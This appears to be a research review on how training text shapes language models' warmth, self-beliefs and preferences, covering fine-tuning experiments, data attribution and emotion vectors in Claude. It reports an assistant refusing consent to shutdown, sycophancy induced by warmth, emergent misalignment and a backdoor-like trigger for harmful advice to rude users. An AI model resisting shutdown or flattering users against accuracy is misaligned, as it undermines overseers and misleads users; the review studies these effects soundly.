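All three negative beliefs lowered performance on Social IQa, the test of everyday social reasoning. On a first-person version of its questions, models with negative beliefs scored 4 to 18 points lower than those with the corresponding positive beliefs. I don't think this shows a loss of understanding.

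 A model that leans towards bleak answers will fail any question whose correct answer is that a friend is grateful.

Training on the neutral reactions also made two models less likely to suggest that users in distress seek help, which matters for anyone building a companion app. On 40 messages the team wrote in the voice of such users, Llama 3.1 8B suggested seeking help 33 percentage points less often after this training, and Qwen3 8B 23 points less often. Gemma 4 E4B's rate fell by 10 points, which could be chance. The neutral reactions expressed no negative belief, so the cause was probably just practice at talking like an ordinary person.

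The study's main weakness is in the inventory. When the team took each reply's score in Llama 3.1 8B and subtracted how probable the reply was after the bare instruction "Say something", the shift at untrained levels fell to 6.1 points. The trained belief then made up 35.9% of the choices on its side, hardly more than a third. The shift was therefore mostly a preference for certain kinds of sentence in any context. If a core belief is also supposed to show up in every context, the inventory can't distinguish it from a habit of phrasing, and the case for something deeper rests mainly on the "I don't know" result and needs testing. The shift also fell to between 44% and 88% of its size when the models had no system prompt or an ordinary assistant's prompt instead of the instruction to talk like a person seeing a counsellor.

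### Body language in stories

The first two studies fine-tuned models on the replies themselves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model to tell stories in which one human character helps another, either with a spreadsheet or with something painful, such as the death of a 14-year-old dog. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the conversations, in which the helper is always competent and never mentions liking or disliking the task. Another model, Kimi K2, added the narration.

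The researchers made three sets of 4,000 stories. In one, helpers liked spreadsheets and disliked emotional support. In another, the preferences were reversed, and in the neutral set the narration implied no attitude. The narration in the first two sets implied the preference through the helper's behavior. A helper who liked the task might pull the papers closer and speak faster, and one who disliked it might tense up or grip a pen until the knuckles went pale. The researchers used two judge models to remove every story in which the narrator named the preference outright. They then fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on each set four times, presenting each story as a reply to a user who had asked for one.

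Then they showed the model 400 pairs of tasks, each in both orders, asked which task it would prefer to do, and recorded the probability of each answer.

| Kimi K2.6 chooses | Before training | After neutral stories | Helpers like spreadsheets | Helpers dislike spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets over emotional support | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles over comforting books and films | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |

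No story involved the tasks in the second row. The slant also carried over to two other pairs of tasks. After stories in which helpers liked spreadsheets, the model chose investment questions over celebrations and gifts 50% of the time, compared with 37% after the opposite stories. It chose tabletop strategy games over heartfelt writing, such as a wedding toast, 41% of the time after the first set of stories and 24% after the second.

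The experiment also worked with Latin and botany, so the effect isn't limited to emotional topics. The results for GPT-4.1 are less clear. It chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before training, 67% after training on stories that favoured them and 19% after training on stories that did not. Neutral stories also moved it substantially towards emotional support, so the small drop to 19% may have nothing to do with body language.

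Each slanted training set combined two attitudes, so we can't tell whether the model picked up a liking for spreadsheets or a dislike of comforting people. The researchers also didn't check whether the way the model comforts people changed. A model that chooses spreadsheets when asked might still write the same condolence letter as before.

### Which characters an assistant takes after

*Story Imprinting* tested which characters an assistant takes after when it is trained on stories. The training set had 4,000 stories with helpful characters and 4,000 with dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began to talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The paper also repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case bees are easier to learn.

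The researchers then held ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 in which they told it not to do something. It showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. They call this the *affinity effect*, meaning that an assistant adopts more from characters who resemble it. The difference was smaller, roughly 30% versus 20%, when both characters were polite and one gave help while the other asked for it.

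The model had learned both habits, and a system prompt that made it dismissive brought out the one involving crows. The same happened in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base. It mostly followed the helpful characters when prompted to continue dialogues with a polite AI, but it followed the dismissive and sarcastic ones when the dialogues were with Fred, an irritable man who would rather be watching television.

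Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways besides helpfulness, so it is hard to say which similarities between a character and the model matter. To avoid this problem, researchers wrote stories that differed only in the university named on a mug or a sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of characters from universities like Yale 49.6% of the time, and the habit of characters from universities like Wichita State 21.7% of the time. Nobody had trained GPT-4.1 to present itself as a Yale graduate, so the similarities that matter can include ones its developers never chose.

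If the affinity effect holds for ordinary fiction, confidants, doctors and sensible aunts would have the most influence on an assistant's manner. A jealous husband would have less, however many novels he appears in. This is a guess based on results from stories about bees. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater influence than stories about people, which suggests that fiction about humans could shape an assistant about as much as fiction about AI, such as *Her*.

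### How far the changes went beyond the text

| | Training text | What it did not describe | Effect of the control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,667 warm replies | Wrong answers | Cold replies: errors between 3 points higher and 13 lower |
| Wu and colleagues | 343 reactions per belief | Declining to answer factual questions | Neutral reactions: "worthy" 14 to 24 points higher |
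| *Story Imprinting* | 4,000 stories per set | The assistant's own choice of task | Neutral stories: spreadsheets 7 points higher in Kimi K2.6 |

In some of these experiments, the training text is more similar to the resulting behaviour than in others. The two are most similar for warmth, because the team counted validating language as part of being warm, and telling people that their feelings make sense is fairly similar to telling them they are right. An incapable person's thoughts about a late bus have much less in common with a quiz question. The stories are even less similar to the behaviour in one respect, because the text describes a character's pale knuckles and the behaviour is a statement by the assistant about itself.

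Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original is not enough, because training on neutral text can also change the results. In the control column, neutral text moved two of the three measures, one of them by as much as many of the deliberate interventions did. Without the neutral reactions, a researcher could easily have concluded that the 343 "worthy" reactions had taught Llama 3.1 8B self-respect, but more than half of the change came from learning to chat about neutral subjects such as buses.

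Experiments with prompts suggest that the fine-tuning data mainly selected patterns the models already had. An instruction to be warm produced some of the same errors as warmth training. When Wu and colleagues described a belief in the prompt, they reproduced its effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. A prompt doesn't permanently change a model, so the connections between sympathy and agreement, or between self-doubt and "I don't know", must already have been there. The models most likely learned them from human writing in pretraining, though earlier post-training could have contributed.

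That reading fits the bee result less well. Earlier writing can't have included many helpful characters who bring up bees when told not to do something, so the models learned that connection from the new stories. The researchers think the result may conflict with the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the characters a model has already learned.

### From small datasets to pretraining

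Fine-tuning experiments like these are good at showing that a kind of text can have an effect, and in which direction. They can compare datasets that differ only in a helper's attitude, which web crawls don't provide. It is harder to tell whether such text has the same effect in pretraining, because the conditions differ in several ways.

The first is concentration, since all 343 reactions in a set came from the same belief, whereas a real forum has confident and hopeless people in the same thread. When Wu and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the reactions for a negative belief, reactions from other negative beliefs weakened the specific effect by 6.2 points more than neutral reactions did. Part of that difference arises because the measure subtracts the shift towards the other beliefs. Still, conflicting text probably dilutes an effect more than irrelevant text does.

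*Story Imprinting* has mixed evidence on whether a small share of stories can change a model's behavior. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helper gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In a stricter test with fixed questions and an unrelated insult, the same 100 stories had almost no effect, and it took 2,000 such stories to produce an effect. The affinity effect was also substantially weaker in the base model when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

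The difference in scale makes the comparison even harder. The 8,000 stories about bees and crows total about 5.5 million tokens, roughly one part in 550,000 of a corpus the size of Dolma. Such a corpus already contains far more helpers, of every temperament, so it is the balance between them that could influence a model. No audit has measured how often fictional helpers respond attentively or impatiently when somebody cries.

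The fine-tuning text also comes later in training than pretraining text does. Post-training may remove the effects of pretraining text or even reverse them, as it did with the documents about misaligned AI. None of the three teams put a model through full post-training after the slanted text, so nothing corrected its effects.

Finally, language models wrote nearly all of the training text. GPT-4o produced both the warm replies and the six sets of reactions, so the fine-tuned models may have learned how GPT-4o portrays kindness or self-doubt. People write less consistently. A widow's post about her husband can be funny in one line and desperate in the next, so a set of such posts would give a model a weaker and more confusing signal than 343 reactions generated on request.

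Before the experimental fine-tuning, Kimi K2.6 chose emotional support over spreadsheets 64% of the time. Fine-tuning on stories shows that fiction could have produced this result, but so could the developer's example replies or the wording of the question. The method is limited because changing the model further will not reveal which one did.

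## Tracing a reply back to training documents

Data attribution starts with a model's reply and looks for the training documents that influenced it, which is the reverse of a fine-tuning experiment. The most direct method would be to delete one document, retrain the model and see how much the probability of the reply changed. Testing every document in a corpus of a billion this way would take a billion training runs, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically.

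### The influence function

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and researchers brought them to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if one document had slightly more weight in training:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the document, θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of a reply. L is the loss, the penalty for predicting the document's tokens badly.

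- ∇L(z, θ), the gradient of the document's loss, lists how fast that penalty rises as each parameter increases. Training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average penalty over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Its inverse shrinks any movement that would spoil the predictions for many other documents, and enlarges movements that hardly affect them.
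- ∇f(θ), the gradient of the output, lists how fast the log probability of the reply rises as each parameter increases.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The first affects politeness in general, and most documents have some bearing on it. The second matters only after somebody mentions a breakup, so few documents do. The reply to explain is "I'm so sorry", written to a user whose boyfriend has left, and its gradient is (2, 1). The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the two do not interact. The inverse Hessian therefore multiplies the first entry by ¼ and the second by 2. (All these numbers are invented.)

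| Document | Gradient of its loss | Influence | Result without the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite letter to a customer | (−4, 0) | −[2 × ¼ × (−4) + 1 × 2 × 0] = 2 | 8 |
| Forum reply comforting somebody after a breakup | (0, −2) | −[2 × ¼ × 0 + 1 × 2 × (−2)] = 4 | 2 |
| Post mocking people whose partners left them | (2, 1) | −[2 × ¼ × 2 + 1 × 2 × 1] = −3 | −5 |

The letter has the larger gradient, but the forum reply has twice the influence because many other documents hold the politeness parameter in place. Without the Hessian, the letter would rank above the forum reply. The mocking post makes the model's reply less likely.

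If the corpus has 1,000 documents, adding a second copy of the forum reply raises the log probability by about 4/1,000, or 0.004. This would raise a reply's probability from 10% to about 10.04%.

### Why large models need approximations

The formula works well for simple models whose training has a single best solution. A large language model has no such solution, because many settings of its parameters would do about equally well and developers stop training before the parameters settle. The Hessian is also far too big, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Researchers must also compute a separate gradient for each document they consider.

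Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a way to estimate influence in models of that size. They treated the layers as independent and replaced each layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of much smaller matrices that a computer can invert. They considered only some of the parameters, leaving out the attention layers, and searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, a small fraction of the pretraining text.

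The team checked these estimates against a slower calculation of how the trained model would respond to a small adjustment that keeps it close to its existing parameters. The two agreed fairly well. But the team did not retrain a model without the passages estimated to be influential, so the check does not show that deleting them would have changed the reply.

### An assistant that did not want to be switched off

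The 2023 results from Grosse and colleagues are dated, but they include a rare attempt to trace replies in which an assistant speaks of its own wishes. In one exchange, someone tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses and adds that it enjoys "living and learning". The researchers looked for the training documents that influenced this reply, using models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

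For the smallest model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that were used to "existing" under their own authority, and another an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The ship's computer, Hal, says it enjoys working with people, and a crew member suspects it is lonely. The second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In a separate search, limited to text with distinctive words from the exchange, the top result was a chronically ill person's account of a bad day, written as an argument between parts of the body.

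These passages share little wording with the reply, but all three involve a parting or a struggle to carry on. Only one is about an AI. When a model writes as an AI with wishes, it may therefore draw on writing about human suffering as well as science fiction.

Other replies showed the same change with scale. In one, the assistant declined a deal to be slightly harmful now in exchange for being very harmless later. In the smallest model, the top training passage shared the phrase "a race to the bottom" with the refusal, while in the largest, the top passage discussed how to design goals for AI systems.

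Single passages also had less influence in the largest model. Grosse and colleagues scaled their figures so that an influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage raises the log probability of the whole reply by 1. The top passage for the refused deal scored 0.681 in the smallest model, enough to nearly double the reply's probability, and 0.126 in the largest, enough to raise it by about 13%. Long replies are so improbable to begin with that thousands of passages must contribute to them, so a model probably didn't learn to sound lonely from any single story.

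Word order mattered even though the connections were abstract. A passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. By that rule, "Her husband had died, and she could not sleep" could help a model continue a message about a husband's death much more than "She could not sleep after her husband died" would.

The method has a major limitation for studying assistants, because the team estimated influence only in pretrained models, while the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model. The estimates therefore concern how the model became able to produce such a reply, not whether raters later rewarded it. The team also excluded passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, since these often looked irrelevant. It did not know whether they were errors, and removing odd-looking results makes the remaining ones look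 more sensible.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue, a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

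### Calculating influence through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximate Hessian. Its method works backward through a completed training run, one step at a time, and calculates how the weight of each document at each step affected the final output. It also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the documents, so two runs differ only if their data differ. The method can therefore describe one particular model rather than the average of many.

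To test MAGIC, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on example instructions and answers, then deleted a random 1% of the examples, retrained the model, and measured its loss on exam questions. They repeated this with different deletions and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean that MAGIC had ranked all the retrained models correctly. Two older methods, including the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, did no better than guessing.

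That failure weakens the case for the 2023 rankings, although it involved fine-tuning and exam questions, while the rankings involved pretraining and a plea not to be shut down. Holding the random choices fixed also makes the test harder for methods designed to predict an average over many runs.

MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, because an influence function treats the effect of removing several examples as the sum of their individual effects. The effect of deleting every romance novel from a corpus might be harder to predict than the effect of a random deletion of the same size, since romance novels can substitute for each other.

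The main obstacle is cost, because each reply needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. For the models that Tice and colleagues trained for about $35,000 each, tracing one reply would cost $105,000 to $175,000. The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, which can take work to set up. Ilyas and Engstrom's language experiments covered only fine-tuning, so they do not show that MAGIC can trace a reply to the novels and forums in the pretraining data.

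### Matching the words

Text matching takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for long stretches of text that appear word for word in a reply. It returns the matching documents within seconds.

Tracing a reply back to training documents is a good way to find out whether a model has copied something. If a model writes a love poem and four of its lines appear in a document from 2009, the model probably didn't invent those lines. But matching wording doesn't show that a particular document caused the reply. "I'm so sorry for your loss" must appear in a huge number of documents, and deleting any one of them would make practically no difference to how often a model writes it.

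A document can also influence a reply without sharing any long phrase with it. If the estimates for the shutdown exchange are right, the scene with Hal is an example, and a search for exact matches would miss it. Word matching would have found the kind of passage that ranked highest for the smallest model.

### Documents that activate a persona

A third approach is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied persona features, which are directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm or manipulativeness. They wanted to know what kind of web page corresponds to the features behind emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

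Researchers used four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and selected 23 features that produced harmful replies when strengthened. They then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's average activation across their tokens. The top documents included fan pages about villains, stories about domination, and sarcastic opinion posts. Few adult pages activated the features, but those that did activated them strongly.

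First-person accounts of abuse also ranked highly. A developer who filtered out the top-ranked documents to make a model safer could therefore delete survivors' accounts of controlling partners. Like heavy toxicity filtering, this might make the model worse at recognising abuse.

To test whether the documents could produce the behaviour, the team fine-tuned models on them. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking did identify documents that affect the feature. The effect on replies was much weaker. For three features, the team selected 1,000 suitable documents, had a model write a matching user request for each, and removed leftover web formatting. The most harmful result came from Gemma 3 27B, where 4.6% of answers were misaligned, but 32% were incoherent.

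The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new requests and replies. Gemma 3 27B, trained on these pairs, gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Training on pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0%. Evidently the subject of the documents mattered, and so did turning them into assistant replies in a model's own phrasing. Vetter and colleagues got 35% by training the same model on subtly harmful medical advice. Each rate comes from asking only eight questions repeatedly.

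The failure with human-written text doesn't show that such text is harmless in pretraining. A fan page is a strange reply to a user's question, and the models' incoherent answers suggest that this format disrupted them.

The ranking also doesn't show where the features came from. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so nobody outside the companies knows whether a particular document was in it. The team used a sample from Dolma 3, a newer version of the Allen Institute's corpus, as a proxy. Even with the right corpus, a strong response would show that a document resembles what the feature represents, not that it helped to create the feature. A story written after a model's release could activate the model's villain feature as strongly as any other story, even though the model wasn't trained on it.

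### Estimating the mixture of a closed model

Outsiders may be able to estimate a model's training mixture even when the company keeps its corpus secret. A model that predicts text well should produce different kinds of text in roughly the proportions it learned from, much as the toy model in the first section would write *hurt* 48% of the time.

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to open base models. They prompted each model with only the marker that begins a text, generated 5,000 to 10,000 samples, and had GPT-4o-mini sort these into web pages, code, books, academic papers and reference works. A person who checked the sorting on real training documents agreed with it 86% of the time.

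They then compared the samples with the actual training data for models trained on three open corpora. The table gives the correlation between a category's share of the training data and its share of what the models wrote.

| Category | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.916 |
| Reference works | 0.832 |
| Academic papers | 0.824 |
| Code | 0.679 |
| Books | 0.374 |

The estimate is weakest for books, the most likely source of long love stories. This may be because a novel has many tokens but only one beginning. If the model always starts from the beginning of a text, it may seldom start a novel, even when novels made up much of its training data.

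The correlation of 0.916 for web pages means that models trained on more web text wrote more of it, but not that the estimated shares were correct. The comparison also involves only three mixtures, however many models Liu and colleagues included, because there were only three corpora.

They did not test the method on closed assistants, where it would be most useful. Users usually can't make ChatGPT or Claude generate text without a prompt, and post-training has changed what these models write. If the samples were full of helpful answers, they would reflect post-training more than the pretraining corpus.

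The category of web pages is too broad for studying relationships, because it groups a breakup forum with online shops. Researchers could instead label the samples by topic, using the tool from Wettig and colleagues. If 4.8% of 10,000 samples were about social life, as in their unfiltered corpus, the standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points, easily small enough to tell that corpus from one filtered with FineWeb-Edu. But researchers would first have to check, on open models, that the share of samples about social life follows the share in the training data.

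### Love and grief

No published study appears to trace an assistant's condolences, its advice about a marriage or its answer to "I love you" back to training documents. Grosse and colleagues mostly traced replies about facts, mathematics, code and the assistant's own nature. Ilyas and Engstrom used exam questions and encyclopedia text. The reply about being shut down comes closest to an emotional one, but it is about the assistant's wishes rather than a user's feelings.

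*Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) reports a failed attempt to measure the influence of emotional wording. Brazilek and Dunn wrote pairs of short passages about animals that were meant to differ in a single feature of style. In one pair, a crew member finds either a "trembling, frightened" animal or a "motionless" one. They used MAGIC to estimate how much each passage influenced a model's answers about animal welfare. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They think that passages so alike have nearly identical gradients, and that noise from the order of training is larger than the difference.

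They then used the simpler method of training separate models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times on 100 passages with emotion words and five times on the 100 matching passages without them. For each model, they measured how much higher the average log probability per token was for an answer that favoured animal welfare than for one that did not. The difference was 0.77 in the original model, 0.66 after training with emotion words and 0.49 after training without them, so emotional writing preserved more of the model's existing leaning. In Mistral 7B, the two versions differed by only 0.04, which could be chance. The paired passages may also differ in more than wording, since a motionless animal is in a different condition from a trembling one.

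A small open model would be a practical place to start tracing replies about love. Researchers could set f to the difference in log probability between "I love you too" and "I can't love you back, because I'm an AI". Documents that only teach the model English would make both replies more likely, so their effects on f would largely cancel out. For a model of the size Wettig and colleagues used, one trace would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,600, provided MAGIC works for pretraining. The model would also need some post-training, and the calculation would have to include the post-training examples. To test whether the highest-ranked documents made the difference, researchers could then delete them and retrain the model from the same starting point.

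## Emotion representations inside the model

Data attribution requires the training documents, which most companies keep secret. Interpretability researchers instead study a model's internal workings, which they can do without those documents. They can compare the same model at several stages of training to help work out when a tendency, such as consoling people, appeared.

### Finding a direction and steering along it

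As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for the direction in which the point moves when a text involves, say, love. They usually find this direction by averaging the activations for many texts about love and subtracting the average for texts about all the emotions under study.

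Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 0) for loving stories, (1, 4) for sad ones and (0, 8) for calm ones. The overall average is (2, 4), so the "loving" vector is (5, 0) − (2, 4) = (3, −4). To see how loving a new text is, researchers compute the cosine similarity between its activation and the vector. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A reply with the activation (4, 3) is at right angles to the "loving" vector, so it scores 0.

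Reading a vector in this way shows only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, researchers steer the model by adding some of the vector to each activation *h*:

new h = h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here *v* is the vector, ‖v‖ is its length, μ is the average length of the model's activations and *c* is the chosen strength. With μ at 5 and *c* at 0.1, steering moves the activation (4, 3) to (4.3, 2.6) and raises its cosine similarity with "loving" from 0 to about 0.10. If the model then writes more affectionately, the direction has a causal effect on its writing.

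### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of this kind, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 171 words for emotions. For each word, the researchers had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, body language, dialogue and thoughts. In one "loving" story, a man overhears his partner laughing on a secret phone call and feels curiosity and tenderness rather than suspicion.

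The team fed the stories back into the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, and removed patterns that were prominent in unemotional dialogues, since these could distort the measurements. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

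The vectors differed most in pleasantness, which accounted for 26% of the variation, and then in intensity, which accounted for 15%. For 45 of the emotions, the team compared these dimensions with people's ratings and found correlations of 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Psychologists have long described human emotions with the same two dimensions. The team did not find this surprising, because a much simpler program would probably arrange the words similarly, so the result is mostly a check that the method works.

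The team sorted the vectors into ten groups. One group included "loving", "compassionate", "grateful" and "kind", while another included "infatuated", "jealous", "heartbroken" and "worthless". Presumably, most of Claude's stories about infatuation are about longing for someone unavailable, as are many novels.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticises even this term. It points out that a human emotion has no uniform signature in the brain, and that Claude's vectors change its output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. This objection is to the term and does not undermine the steering results. A single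 consistent direction for each emotion word is also roughly what one would expect from a system that learned about emotions by reading.

### Before a caring reply

In Anthropic's format, the last token before Claude's reply is the colon after "Assistant". Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion vector readings at this colon with those at the end of the user's message, using eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's. The "loving" reading was higher at the colon in all eight cases, even when the user had called Claude's last answer a waste of time. Readings at the colon also predicted the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). So the model represents much of a reply's tone before it writes the first word, although eight messages is a small sample.

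These readings depend on context as well as on the user's latest words. In one pair of messages, a user who has been married for ten years describes an anniversary party with friends and live music. The user says the marriage has lately been "good" in one message and "hard" in the other, and the rest of the wording is the same. The "happy" reading before the reply was substantially higher for the "good" message.

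The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words. The team looked for a lasting mood belonging to one character and found no convincing sign of one. If Claude sounds warm throughout a long conversation, it may be because the model recomputes the appropriate tone at each token from the text so far.

Claude represents the other speaker's emotions along separate directions from the present speaker's. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "the other speaker is loving" and greeted it with "Hi, Claude", it wrote about missing a woman who had held it close. The closest vectors to this direction among those for the present speaker's emotions were "grief-stricken" and "heartbroken", with cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.26. The researchers suggest that this reflects compassion. It could also reflect a skew in the training text, because people write some of their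 most loving sentences about the dead. The researchers did not test either explanation.

### Steering towards love

The team tested sycophancy with conversations in which Claude could either hold to an accurate view or give in to the user. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the replies more sycophantic. Subtracting any of the three made the replies less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made replies harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

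In one example, a user believes their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explains coincidence and selective memory, proposes a test with a sealed and dated painting, and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it calls the paintings a gift and ends with a yellow heart. With "loving" subtracted, it gives much the same explanation as it does without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swears at the user, tells them they are having a breakdown and orders them to see a psychiatrist.

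The team saw a related pattern without any steering. A user said their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was strongly active while Claude acknowledged the comfort this gave, and less active when Claude then explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

These results support the link between warmth and agreement that Ibrahim and colleagues found by fine-tuning. Steering also avoids the main weakness of that experiment, which used rewritten replies that might have contained softened corrections. One possible mechanism is vocabulary. The "loving" vector directly makes words such as "treasure" more likely, and the words it makes least likely include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which people use to express doubt.

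The effect is not specific to love, however, since "happy" and "calm" did the same. The steering was also strong compared with normal activations. In another of the study's experiments, the average cosine similarity between "loving" and the activation just before Claude's reply was 0.033. Adding the vector at a strength of 0.1 would raise that to roughly 0.13, four times the usual level. Steering this strongly shows the direction in which the vector changes a reply, but ordinary variation in warmth probably has a smaller effect.

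### Love scenes or care?

All these vectors come from stories that Claude wrote. The "loving" vector might therefore represent how Claude writes love scenes and have little to do with what normally produces a caring reply.

Steering partly answers this, because adding the vector changes replies, whatever the vector represents. But it also changes their style. The steered reply about the paintings advises the user to "Paint the sunrise after storms", which sounds more like a greetings card than a concerned friend. Perhaps the vector represents a sentimental writing style, and contradiction doesn't fit that style.

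To check whether the vectors contained the stories' plots, the team steered Claude with them and asked "What just happened?" Claude invented no events and replied that the conversation had only just begun. The vectors therefore probably don't contain particular plots, but they could still contain a style.

A better test used messages that were identical except for the dose of Tylenol the user claimed to have taken. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the model's "afraid" representation became more active and its "calm" representation less active. Literary style can hardly explain that change. The test covers fear, though, and the study has no equally clean test for love.

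The most relevant check used a second set of vectors that the team extracted from dialogues between a person and an AI. On 12 everyday situations, such as the death of a dog, the story vectors and the dialogue vectors agreed fairly well, with an average R² of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much lower for "loving" and "calm", which the team suggests people express differently in dialogue and in stories. So this check resolves the objection for most emotions but not for two of the three that increased sycophancy. Claude wrote both the stories and the dialogues, so both sets of vectors could reflect its conventions. It would help to repeat the sycophancy test with the "loving" vector from dialogues, and to extract vectors from real people's messages to each other.

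The model has learned some conventions of fiction. The team found separate directions inside it for emotions that a character has reason to feel but does not show. In one scene, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him, and a friend offers to help. When the team steered the model towards hidden fear, it had David answer, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." This is a single example, but it resembles the stereotype in the tests where models attributed more anger and less fear to men than to women.

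### The base model and the finished Claude

The study's evidence on where the emotion vectors come from is a comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. Sofroniew and colleagues gave both models the same neutral and emotionally difficult prompts and measured the vectors just before the reply. The table gives average cosine similarities.

| Vector | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
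| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 |
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Loving | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Exasperated | −0.011 | −0.030 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |

The base model was already inclined to respond with care. Before post-training, "empathetic", "sympathetic" and "compassionate" had the three highest averages of all 171 emotions. Post-training raised "loving" by only about a fifth. Its larger effects were to make Claude more sombre and thoughtful and to reduce both pleasant and unpleasant excitement. The changes were similar on neutral and difficult prompts (a correlation of 0.90), so Claude did not learn this tone only for difficult conversations.

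The replies changed accordingly. One user said they had stopped talking to most people because only Claude really listened, and asked Claude not to tell them to spend less time with it. The base model replied that it was "honored by your trust", gently raised its concern, and said it hoped to help while "maintaining our special connection". The finished model described the isolation as warning signs it could not ignore. The "loving" representation was highly active in both models, so similar warmth can come with quite different advice.

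A preference for comforting people also appears before post-training. The team had the base model and the finished model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then ranked the activities by each model's choices. Providing emotional support to someone who is struggling ranked fifth for the base model and sixth for the finished one, while formatting spreadsheets ranked in the lower half for both. *Story Imprinting* found a similar preference in Kimi K2.6 but could not show where it came from. In Claude, at least, the developer's example replies can't be the only source, because the base model already had the preference.

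Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the emotion vectors are "likely to be largely inherited from pretraining". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, omits the "likely". The researchers took the vectors from the finished model and assumed that they meant the same thing in the base model. Steering with the vectors shifted the base model's preferences in much the same way as the finished model's, which supports this assumption. Extracting new vectors from the base model would have tested it more directly.

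What a model inherits from pretraining can come from sources other than novels and forums. When the team asked the base model how it felt about being withdrawn from service, it described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic, so its pretraining text must have included writing about Anthropic's assistants or conversations with them. Some of the care in the base model's replies may therefore come from text about earlier assistants, or from text that those assistants wrote.

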